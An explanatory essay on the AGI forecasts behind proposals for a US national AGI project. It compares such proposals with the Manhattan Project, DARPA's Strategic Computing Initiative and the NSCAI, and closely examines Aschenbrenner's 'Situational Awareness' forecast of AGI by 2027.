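# The AGI timelines behind proposals for a US national AGI project

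## What a national AGI project is and which forecasts the case for one needs

A national AGI project is a programme that the US government runs, funds or coordinates to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or to build it before another country does. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do all or nearly all of the mental work that people do. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an AGI programme of that kind. People have made the comparison again since, for instance when discussing the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme that began in 2025.

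A government that pays for a national AGI project has to rely on forecasts about when AGI will arrive, how close China is to it, what the first country to have it would gain, and how much difference public money would make. Some proposals attach dates to these forecasts, while others imply a deadline without giving a date.

### AGI and superintelligence

Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI, and their forecasts depend on the definition they use. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system to be at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and field. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a lower bar, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with the batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,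 has spoken of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". A forecaster who has the educated adult in mind may give an earlier year than one who is thinking of the best living mathematician, even if they agree about everything else.

Some researchers would drop the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, and that a definition nobody can measure barely counts as one. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. The proposals for a national project mostly still use the term AGI, to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

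*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses "superintelligence" for a further step beyond AGI, a system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual account of how AGI would lead to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. This could happen quickly, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open the possibility that it would be slow enough for states and societies to adapt. So a proposal that gives a date for AGI and then promises the military benefits of superintelligence also needs a forecast of the time between the two.

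### Four forms of project

The phrase "national project" covers arrangements that differ widely in who does the work. The government can run its own laboratory, where it employs the researchers, owns the computers and keeps the results. It can contract with firms for specified work on its own terms. It can give lighter help, such as federal land, faster permits or electricity, while the firms raise the money and own what they build. The lightest option is coordination, in which officials share intelligence, agree on security rules and bring the companies together but buy and build nothing.

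A forecast can justify one of these without justifying another. If a shortage of electricity is holding American developers back, help with power plants would suffice, and a government laboratory would face the same shortage. If the worry is that Chinese spies will steal the finished model, security rules might be enough. Proposals are often vague about which form they mean. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that Washington would be asking around 2026 or 2027 whether it needed an "AGI Manhattan Project", by which he meant a government-led effort. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, which calculates how much computing power such a project could buy, leaves open how far it would rely on private firms.

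### The four premises

The case for a project rests on four claims:

- The arrival premise: AGI will come by a certain date, or soon.
- The rival premise: China is trying to reach AGI and could get there first.
- The advantage premise: whoever is first gains a large and lasting lead in power.
- The added-value premise: a national project would bring AGI sooner, or more securely, than private firms would alone.

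Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the advocates' argument in much the same way. They say the advocates assume that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who holds that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. "Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". In this reconstruction, the advocates reason that AGI would automate most labour, that automation would make economic and technical progress much faster, and that this progress would bring military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether a country should race, not whether its government should run the effort, so their list has no equivalent of the added-value premise.

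A hypothetical example shows why the case for a national project depends on each claim. Suppose Congress considers spending $100 billion on a laboratory that will reach AGI in 2030, and the planners expect China to get there in 2031 and American firms, left alone, in 2032. If AGI is actually thirty years away, the laboratory's chips will be obsolete long before it arrives. If China is not trying to build AGI, there is no race to win. If the runner-up catches up within months and suffers no harm in the meantime, being first was worth little. And if the firms would have reached AGI in 2030 anyway, the laboratory made no difference. Even if any of these claims fails, there might be other reasons for public spending, since AGI that people can control might cure diseases and raise incomes, and it is better to have those benefits sooner. But that is an argument for funding research, not for reaching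 AGI before anyone else.

An advocate could fairly object to the step about China, on the grounds that the US should race even if China does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the advocates' view as a prisoner's dilemma, a table of payoffs for two countries in which only the order of the numbers matters. A country that races alone gets 4, two countries that both hold back get 3 each, two that both race get 2 each, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. With that ranking, a country does better by racing whatever the other one does. Katzke and Futerman reject the ranking. They argue that a race brings a risk of war, of losing control of the AI and of concentrated power at home, so informed governments would prefer joint restraint even to racing alone, and would race only if they expected the other side to. If they are right, whether to race depends on the evidence about Chinese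 intentions, whereas under the advocates' ranking that evidence affects only the urgency.

The premises depend on different kinds of forecast. The arrival premise depends on the year AGI arrives. It fails if AGI arrives as late as 2060, because there would be no reason to hurry, or as soon as next spring, because there would be no time to hire staff or build facilities. The rival premise depends on how many months China trails or leads the US. The added-value premise depends on how much a project would change the year AGI arrives.

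The advantage premise requires a forecast of how fast capabilities would grow, but not of when AGI would arrive. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military capability and could also defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If the gains were gradual, other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity. They add that the benefit of AGI short of superintelligence might go to the country that spreads it best through its economy, which need not be the one that built it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which examines the strategy and argues that a "US National Project" would be unwise, lists what the advantage would look like and how intelligent an AI it would take as open research questions.

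The value a national project adds also depends on how mature the science is. A crash programme is good at large-scale engineering, but less obviously good at finding a missing idea. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) examined the suggestion that AI research resembled nuclear physics in the 1930s, so that one well-funded actor could reach AGI much sooner than its rivals expected. It judged that basic research on AGI in 2020 was far less mature than nuclear physics had been on the eve of the Manhattan Project.

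### The Manhattan Project and Apollo in figures

President Franklin Roosevelt approved uranium research in October 1939, but the crash programme came later. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Army created the Manhattan Engineer District on August 13, 1942, and Leslie Groves took charge on September 17. The first bomb test was on July 16, 1945. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, count about three years from the project's formal start to the first four bombs, preceded by roughly three years of intensive basic research in the United States and Britain. The project ended in 1946, when Congress established a civilian commission to take over atomic work.

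The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion over five fiscal years, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to Stine (2009), *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for the Congressional Research Service. Common conversions to 2025 dollars range from about $28 billion to about $37 billion, depending on the price index. The project was originally estimated to cost about $148 million and end in 1944. Its final cost was about fifteen times that estimate.

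The project looks much larger when measured as a share of the economy. In its peak year it took 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), which Epoch AI equates to about $122 billion in today's economy. A writer can therefore describe the same project as a $35 billion programme or as one that spent the equivalent of $122 billion in its peak year, and the choice affects how it compares with AI spending.

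Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories. By the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the uranium plants and other works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had cost $1.19 billion, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, had cost $390 million. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had cost $74 million, about 4% of the total.

Private firms did much of this work. Groves recruited Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman, General Electric, Westinghouse and dozens of others. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the reactors at Hanford. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the government paid DuPont's costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar, kept the patents and covered any losses. The fee was one dollar because DuPont feared renewed charges of war profiteering. DuPont also insisted on complete control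 of the work. The Manhattan Project thus combined two of the forms described above, a government laboratory and contracts, and the contracts were by far the larger part.

The Apollo Moon programme ran from fiscal year 1960 to fiscal year 1973 and cost $19.4 billion, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Its spending also peaked at 0.4% of GDP. Epoch AI's figure of 0.8% covers all of NASA.

Stine points out that both programmes had a single clear goal and that the government was the customer for the result. AGI fits neither description well, because nobody has settled what would count as reaching it and the companies pursuing it sell their models to the public.

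### The German bomb

Fear of a rival started the Manhattan Project. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that he believed the German government was supporting the research. According to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt decided that the United States could not risk letting Hitler be the only one to have such bombs. By the summer of 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the plutonium research in Chicago, had warned in a memorandum that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year ahead of the American schedule. Compton had no intelligence reports to go on, so he assumed that good physicists in Germany had reached the same conclusions as good physicists in America.

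The German authorities had concluded that a bomb was not worth attempting, but American scientists, who had a fair idea of what Germany could do, did not know this. In June 1942, the month of Compton's memorandum, the munitions minister Albert Speer became convinced that the effort would be futile, and he backed the V-2 rocket instead. The rocket cost 2 billion marks, while the wartime uranium research is estimated to have cost about 10 million. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. They dispute the historian Mark Walker's view that the German scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, but both sides agree that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort. The fear of a German bomb had some basis at first. Popp and colleagues think that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible by 1944 if Germany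 had begun an aggressive, coordinated project by about mid-1940.

The Army's Alsos mission was a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied advance across Europe. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents showing that Germany had no atomic weapon and lagged far behind even in reactor research. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) quotes his remark that this was eight months before the first American test. British intelligence had come to a similar view by the end of 1943, but Groves declined to rely on it while any report of German activity remained unexplained. By that standard, a lack of evidence for a German bomb could never have halted the American project. German physicists also misjudged the race. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes how those whom the British held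 at Farm Hall after the war had believed they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima.

Work on the bomb continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 because his reason for being there had gone, but nobody else did the same. In his memoir *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat lists his colleagues' reasons for staying. Many wanted to see whether the theory was right. Some hoped that the bomb would end the war with Japan and save American lives, and others feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let someone else decide how the bomb was used. He also recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. So the project continued with new opponents in view after the premise of a rival bomb had failed. It did bring an advantage, but only until the Soviet Union tested its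 own bomb in 1949.

### Kinds of forecast

Compton's memorandum was a forecast by an insider, and such forecasts are common in the AGI debate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect several. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026"; Sam Altman of OpenAI was confident that his company knew how to build AGI; Hassabis thought human-level AI was "probably three to five years away". Insiders see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to spend. They also raise money based on these expectations. OpenAI has cited the race with China when arguing against copyright rules. Insiders can also be too cautious. In November 1942, DuPont's engineers thought regular plutonium production in 1945 was possible but unlikely, yet Hanford was shipping plutonium to Los Alamos by February 1945.

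An expert survey asks many researchers the same question, which is useful for showing how widely they disagree and how their views shift. In 2020, *Roadmap to a Roadmap* said that a large proportion of AI researchers expected AI to outperform humans at many or all tasks within four or five decades. Five years later, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that many researchers and decision-makers expected AGI within ten years. The two papers describe different groups and use different definitions. Such differences are a persistent problem with surveys, because a small change of wording can move the answer by decades. The researchers surveyed also may not forecast AI well, since forecasting it takes a different skill from building it.

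Trend extrapolation starts with something measurable, such as the number of calculations used to train a model, or the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The forecaster extends the trend to estimate when the measure will reach a certain value if the rate holds. Using that date as a forecast of AGI also requires the claim that this value amounts to AGI, and the forecast is no more reliable than that claim.

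On a prediction platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability for a question that has written rules for settling it. The combined forecast changes as news arrives, and readers can judge the forecasters by their accumulated record. But a forecast applies only to the question's written rules, and two questions with "AGI" in the title can have rules that would be met years apart.

All four kinds of forecast mainly help test the arrival premise. The measured lag between American and Chinese models, and what the Chinese government says and funds, are more useful evidence for the rival premise. The added-value premise is the hardest to test because testing it means comparing the project with what private firms would have done without it.

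## National AI programmes before AGI had a date, 1983–2023

About four decades before a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, the US government funded a programme to build thinking machines, the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its sponsors pointed to competition from Japan to get the money. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran the programme from 1983 to 1993 and spent $1 billion on it, on top of its existing computing budget. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme, draws on DARPA's records and interviews with the people who ran it. DARPA commissioned the study and later withdrew its support.

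### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Engineers counted four earlier generations of computer, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The fifth would use many processors at once and reason by formal logic. A programmer would enter facts and rules, and the machine would use them to prove its answers.

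The schedule allowed three years for initial research, four for building the parts and three for a working prototype. The planners wanted a machine that could make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second, when a typical workstation managed about 100,000.

The project produced five working parallel computers and programs for legal reasoning and theorem proving. Few people wanted to buy the machines because ordinary workstations were soon faster. Estimates of the total cost range from about $320 million to $400 million. The higher figure comes from a June 1992 New York Times story, which described the project as "fizzling to a close" with many of its goals unmet. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, remarked that critics had called it reckless ten years earlier and now complained that it had failed to achieve its grand goals.

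### Japan as a selling point

The idea for Strategic Computing came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. He believed that microchips, computer design and AI were all ready for large advances, and that together they could produce intelligent machines. He took the idea to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling the Fifth Generation.

In a September 1982 draft, Kahn used competition with Japan to justify a budget of about $650 million to $730 million over six years. He wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology. Japan had already overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade, and he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

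Some of the alarm was sincere. Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at MIT, feared that Japanese firms would take American advances to market first, and he wrote to warn the presidents of American computer companies. In 1983 the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in *The Fifth Generation* that Japan was about to take over another American invention. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a House committee. Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He recommended substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year. President Reagan signed the funding into law on December 8, 1983.

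Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and come back unworried. They thought the Japanese were far behind in computing and AI and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper still used the threat in private talks with members of Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told the historians. He gave this account after the Japanese project had disappointed, so he may have remembered more doubt than he felt in 1983, and his superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, does seem to have been worried. But if Cooper's memory is right, he was using a fear he didn't share, unlike Arthur Compton, who mistakenly feared a German bomb because he had no intelligence about Germany's work.

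DARPA's official plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), argued on military grounds that smarter computers would help American forces hold out against larger ones. It gave the example of a radar that tracked aircraft automatically in a recent conflict. The other side had the same radar and knew how it behaved. Its pilots approached in groups of four and then split in four directions, and the radar wavered around the empty space between them until it had lost them all. Programmers back home needed several days to correct the fault, and DARPA wanted machines that could adapt in the field.

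### Dates for discoveries

DARPA chose three projects to drive the research: an autonomous vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the navy manage battles. It planned to spend $50 million in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, for a total of about $600 million over the first five years.

DARPA's overall goal was "a broad base of machine intelligence technology", well short of AGI. It expected an autonomous vehicle's vision and movement to be at least comparable to those of lower animals. Even so, its specific targets were far beyond anything that existed. The vehicle was to cross 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. This would require an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) with about 6,500 rules, applying 7,000 rules a second. Expert systems in 1983 had about 2,000 rules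 and applied 50 to 100 a second.

Cooper had insisted on targets and timelines because he thought Congress would not fund the work without them. Kahn objected that nobody could schedule a discovery. He liked to compare the work to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could not have said before they set out what they would find. He thought Apollo was the wrong model, since its engineers knew where they were going and roughly how to get there.

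Kahn agreed under pressure to supply the timelines, on condition that the plan carried no author's name. He asked experts how far their fields could get in five or ten years with enough money, and told them to be ambitious but realistic. Most of the experts belonged to the research community DARPA already funded, which meant many of them stood to receive the money.

Two prominent engineers dissented in a December 1984 review for the Defense Science Board, doubting that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed. Frederick Brooks had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computer, and Robert Everett was president of the Mitre Corporation, a defence research organisation. Brooks wanted the military to instead promote powerful small computers, which commercial competition was already improving. His proposal proved a better forecast of where computing was going than either DARPA's plan or Japan's.

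### What Strategic Computing delivered

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, begun in 1983, did not produce the thinking machine the agency wanted. DARPA cancelled the autonomous vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Expert systems and computer vision, which had looked the most promising in 1983, were the biggest disappointments, while speech recognition and language programs met or beat their targets. The navy received two expert systems for planning and analysis. A program called DART helped plan the movement of supplies in the 1991 Gulf War, and its admirers say it justified everything the initiative had spent on AI.

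Researchers also built computers with many processors working in parallel, but these proved very hard to program. Thinking Machines, the company that made the best-known of them, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. By then DARPA had replaced machine intelligence with high-performance computing as its goal. The initiative ended on June 30, 1993, largely unnoticed, according to Roland and Shiman. Besides bad forecasting, it had suffered from congressional budget cuts in its middle years and from changes of leadership so frequent that Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme.

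The fear of Japan proved largely mistaken. Kahn had warned that the Japanese would outspend the United States five to one, but DARPA's initiative alone cost two to three times as much as the Fifth Generation, although it also funded a wide range of work on chips and computer design. The American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade.

Strategic Computing can take only some of the credit for the United States keeping its lead. Roland and Shiman also credit other federal programmes, the chip and computer manufacturers, Microsoft and the entertainment industry, which advanced computer graphics. Some of the initiative's supporters conceded that the Japanese were on the wrong track before the United States responded. If they were right, the country would probably have kept its lead without a national programme. The alarm had started because Japanese firms had learned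 to make memory chips better and more cheaply than their American rivals. Nobody in either country knew how to make a reasoning machine, so success in manufacturing was a poor guide to who would build one first.

### The National Security Commission on AI

By 2018 the rival was China, and that year Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. According to NSCAI's *The Final Report*, the commission's task was to recommend how to advance AI to meet US national security and defence needs. The report was published in March 2021 and is more than 700 pages long.

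The commissioners set no arrival date for AGI, and their argument did not depend on one. In NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*, they wrote that AI was not a single breakthrough and that the race for it was "not like the space race to the moon". A race to the Moon ends when somebody lands, but armies, spy agencies and companies can keep finding new uses for AI indefinitely, and a country can fall behind at any point, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

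The commissioners' claim about China was also broader than what a case for an AGI project assumes about a rival. They warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change, ITPro reported in *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats*. China could do this even if its government had no interest in AGI. The claim is hard to test because a country can lead in research papers but trail in chips or military use.

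Most of the urgency was about adopting AI. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* summed up the commission's message as a choice between fielding AI quickly and risking defeat in the next big war. The commission wanted the Defense Department to be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning that troops should have basic digital skills, and the computing infrastructure and software to use AI throughout their training and operations. It also wanted the intelligence agencies to try to automate many tasks fully by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. The government could control whether it met these deadlines, but not when AGI would arrive.

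The commission asked for non-military federal funding of AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and for the Defense Department to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025. It described $40 billion for federal AI research as a modest down payment. It also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and proposed a Digital Corps to bring technical staff into government for short periods. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari recalled that nearly everyone the commission consulted agreed on the power of AI, the urgency of investing more and the duty to follow democratic principles. This agreement was enough to support a call for national mobilisation without a forecast of AGI.

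Researchers at the time put the date far beyond any of the commission's deadlines. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast from 352 replies gave a 10% chance by about 2025 and a 50% chance by about 2061. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was more than a century away. A commission that relied on either 50% date would have had a reason to fund basic research, but little reason to press the army to move quickly.

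### From 2021 to early 2024

Over the next three years it became possible to give officials in Washington a near date for AGI and be taken seriously. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, so members of Congress could try the technology for themselves. Researchers had also found that language models improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more computing power, which let forecasters extend the trend and name a year for AGI. The government began to focus on computing power too. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later President Biden ordered companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When Grace and colleagues repeated their expert survey in late 2023, the midpoint forecast for machines that could do every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in their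 2022 survey. Leopold Aschenbrenner would soon popularise a much earlier date, 2027.

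## AGI by 2027 and the forecast of a government project, mid-2024

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had been on its Superalignment team, which worked on how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, relates his account that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company regarded this as a leak. On June 4 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, on his own website. In it he predicted AGI by 2027 and superintelligence by 2030, and expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028.

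He also started an investment fund to bet on AGI, which Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion sixteen months later. So he has a financial interest in people believing his forecast. But he gave his figures in enough detail for readers to redo the calculation.

### Counting orders of magnitude

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter, Aschenbrenner defines AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He expected that it could also do nearly any remote job, though he allowed that robots might take longer and that regulation might slow its spread. The ability to do AI research mattered most to him because an AI with that ability can help build its successor.

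An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so five orders of magnitude are a factor of 100,000. Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times as many calculations as before, and also finds a method that needs only a tenth as many for the same result. The model should then be about as good as one trained the old way with a hundred times as many. Aschenbrenner calls this combined quantity "effective compute". The two factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. He compared the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4 with the period that would end in 2027:

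| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2, which could barely produce a few coherent sentences, to a preschooler. GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on exams. He reasoned that if another 5 orders of magnitude of effective compute brought an equally large jump, models would go from the level of a smart high-school student to that of someone with a PhD, or beyond. With that increase, a laboratory that had needed three months to train GPT-4 would be able to train an equivalent model in about a minute.

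The best guess of 5 orders of magnitude is slightly high. Aschenbrenner estimated the trend at half an order of magnitude a year for compute and the same for algorithms, which comes to 4 over four years. He reached 5 by combining his best guess for algorithms with the top of his range for compute, which would require a computing cluster costing $100 billion or more. He called that "plausible", and thought a cluster costing tens of billions, worth 2 orders of magnitude, "very likely". Some of the difference arises because GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nearly five years before the end of 2027, and five years on trend come to 5. Either way, the discrepancy is about one year, which is small next to a range that runs from a thousandfold to a millionfold.

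The third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling", is missing from the table because he had no common unit for it. A developer unhobbles a model by removing a limitation that keeps it from using what it has learned. For example, early language models had to answer maths problems without any intermediate steps, and they did much better once people prompted them to work through the steps. Aschenbrenner thought this prompting improved performance on reasoning problems by more than a tenfold increase in compute would. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-4's score on a set of practical tasks rose from 5% for the raw model to nearly 40% with further training and tools.

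Aschenbrenner expected the next gains to come from giving a model the background a new employee learns in the first month, letting it operate a computer, and letting it think for longer. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) while reasoning, which he equated to a few minutes of human thought. Several million would be like months. In experiments with the board game Hex, a researcher had found that 1.2 extra orders of magnitude of computing during play could make up for one less in training. If language models worked similarly, Aschenbrenner suggested, 4 more orders of magnitude of thinking would be worth about 3 of training, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker" that could work on a company's project for weeks unsupervised.

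Aschenbrenner was less certain about the date than the phrase "AGI by 2027" suggests. He wrote that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and elsewhere that "we are on course" for it, but warned that the error bars were large. In an addendum, he said only that the single most likely year should fall late in the decade, and accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the median.

The addendum also explains why he thought AGI would come either soon or much later. Companies can go from spending $1 million on a model to spending $100 billion only once, because the size of the economy then limits further increases. Designing chips specially for AI is also a one-time gain. He expected more than 10 orders of magnitude of progress over the decade, then a "long, slow slog". A government that accepts this argument has a reason to prepare for the next few years even if it thinks AGI by 2027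 is unlikely.

### What he measured and what he judged

The compute figures are the best supported. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, had estimated how many calculations went into training each model and found long-run growth of about half an order of magnitude a year. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. The best data concerned ImageNet, an image-recognition test, where researchers had cut the compute needed for a given score by half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider margins of error. The leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, so Aschenbrenner had to infer their recent gains, partly from prices. GPT-4, for instance, cost about as much to use at its release as GPT-3 had, although it was far better. He acknowledged that prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can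 fall without training becoming more efficient.

Adding the two trends together also assumes that a tenfold saving from a better method is equivalent to ten times as many calculations. This may hold when a method wastes less, but researchers usually test new methods on small models, and the savings may differ in large ones. Aschenbrenner may also count the same improvement twice. For example, he counts a model's ability to read longer documents as unhobbling, but describes it as "effectively a large compute efficiency gain".

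The step from effective compute to AGI is the least secure, and it affects the date more than any other assumption. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the prediction was built on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Test scores tend to rise with effective compute, but nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude separate a bright high-school student from a working AI researcher. The school ages are an analogy, which Aschenbrenner called "highly imperfect". GPT-4 could pass exams that few adults would pass, but it failed at tasks that most adults manage. If the remaining distance were 8 orders of magnitude instead of 5, the same trends would reach AGI in about 2031, though by Aschenbrenner's account they would be slowing down by then.

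He also raised a serious problem for his forecast, which he called the data wall: developers were running out of text to train language models on. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while a widely used copy of much of the internet held about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Developers can train on the same text several times, but the benefit fades almost to nothing after about sixteen repetitions. Without a new idea, he wrote, progress would plateau despite all the investment. He bet that the laboratories would find one, a judgement about researchers' ingenuity that could not be extrapolated from trends. His reasons were that they had overcome every earlier obstacle and that people learn much more than models do from a single textbook.

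### From automated research to superintelligence

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimated how many automated researchers a developer could run in 2027. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and that the industry would have tens of millions of AI chips by then. This gave the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory. The automated researchers might also soon work at many times human speed. He assumed that this millionfold increase in effort would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold. Even so, ten years of progress at half an order of magnitude a year would fit into one year. The gain of 5 orders of magnitude would be another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

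The assumption about chips looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Aschenbrenner partly counted in an older chip with a third to a half of an H100's power, and measured in those chips the total is at most 8 to 12 million. If these companies double their stock each year, they will have tens of millions by the end of 2027.

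A tenfold speedup from adding researchers is more doubtful, because they'd need computers to test their ideas. Aschenbrenner considered this the most important bottleneck and credited his friend James Bradbury with the best version of the objection. Bradbury thought the tens of thousands of academics who work on machine learning contribute little to the most advanced models because they lack computing power. If he is right, 100 million automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had been working on other problems and didn't know the laboratories' methods. He also thought automated researchers would waste fewer experiments, since they could check their code exhaustively and would develop better intuitions about what works.

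He had a separate answer to the worry that good ideas get harder to find. He estimated that algorithms had improved a hundredfold in four years, while research staff at a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. If ten times the effort produces a hundred times the progress, then automated researchers who become a hundred times more productive have more than enough capacity for the next round of improvements. But computing power also grew about a hundredfold over four years at his trend rate. If that growth made the new ideas possible, the calculation is little help in predicting what would happen when a developer adds researchers without adding chips.

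Aschenbrenner conceded that such obstacles might cause delays and described a slower path. In 2026 or 2027, AI systems would do most of an engineer's work and make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast. A year later, they would automate more than 90% of the research and make it at least three times as fast. The tenfold speed-up and superintelligence would come in 2028 or 2029. He thought a lead of a few months in superintelligence might decide a war, though other writers dispute this.

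### The Project

Aschenbrenner expected officials to react to AI late and suddenly, as they had to Covid. In March 2020 the country shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He also pointed to the slow start of the atomic programme, when Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant. In *The Project* he predicted that the government would step in around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration, perhaps of an AI that helped amateurs make biological weapons, or after the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories.

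He expected the government to work with the companies roughly as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, not necessarily to nationalise them. It might form a joint venture with the laboratories and the cloud computing companies. The leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the ironic quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. He estimated that $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of GDP, several times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Allied democracies would join, much as Britain had pooled its nuclear work with America's under the 1943 Quebec Agreement.

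"My main claim is not normative, but descriptive," he wrote. But he also argued at length that a government project was the only sane option and that, since it was coming anyway, starting early would be better. The prediction and the recommendation need different evidence. If enough officials believe AGI is near, the government could start a project even if AGI never arrives. And the recommendation could be sound even if Washington ignores it. Calling the project inevitable lets an advocate skip the question of whether the country would be better off without it.

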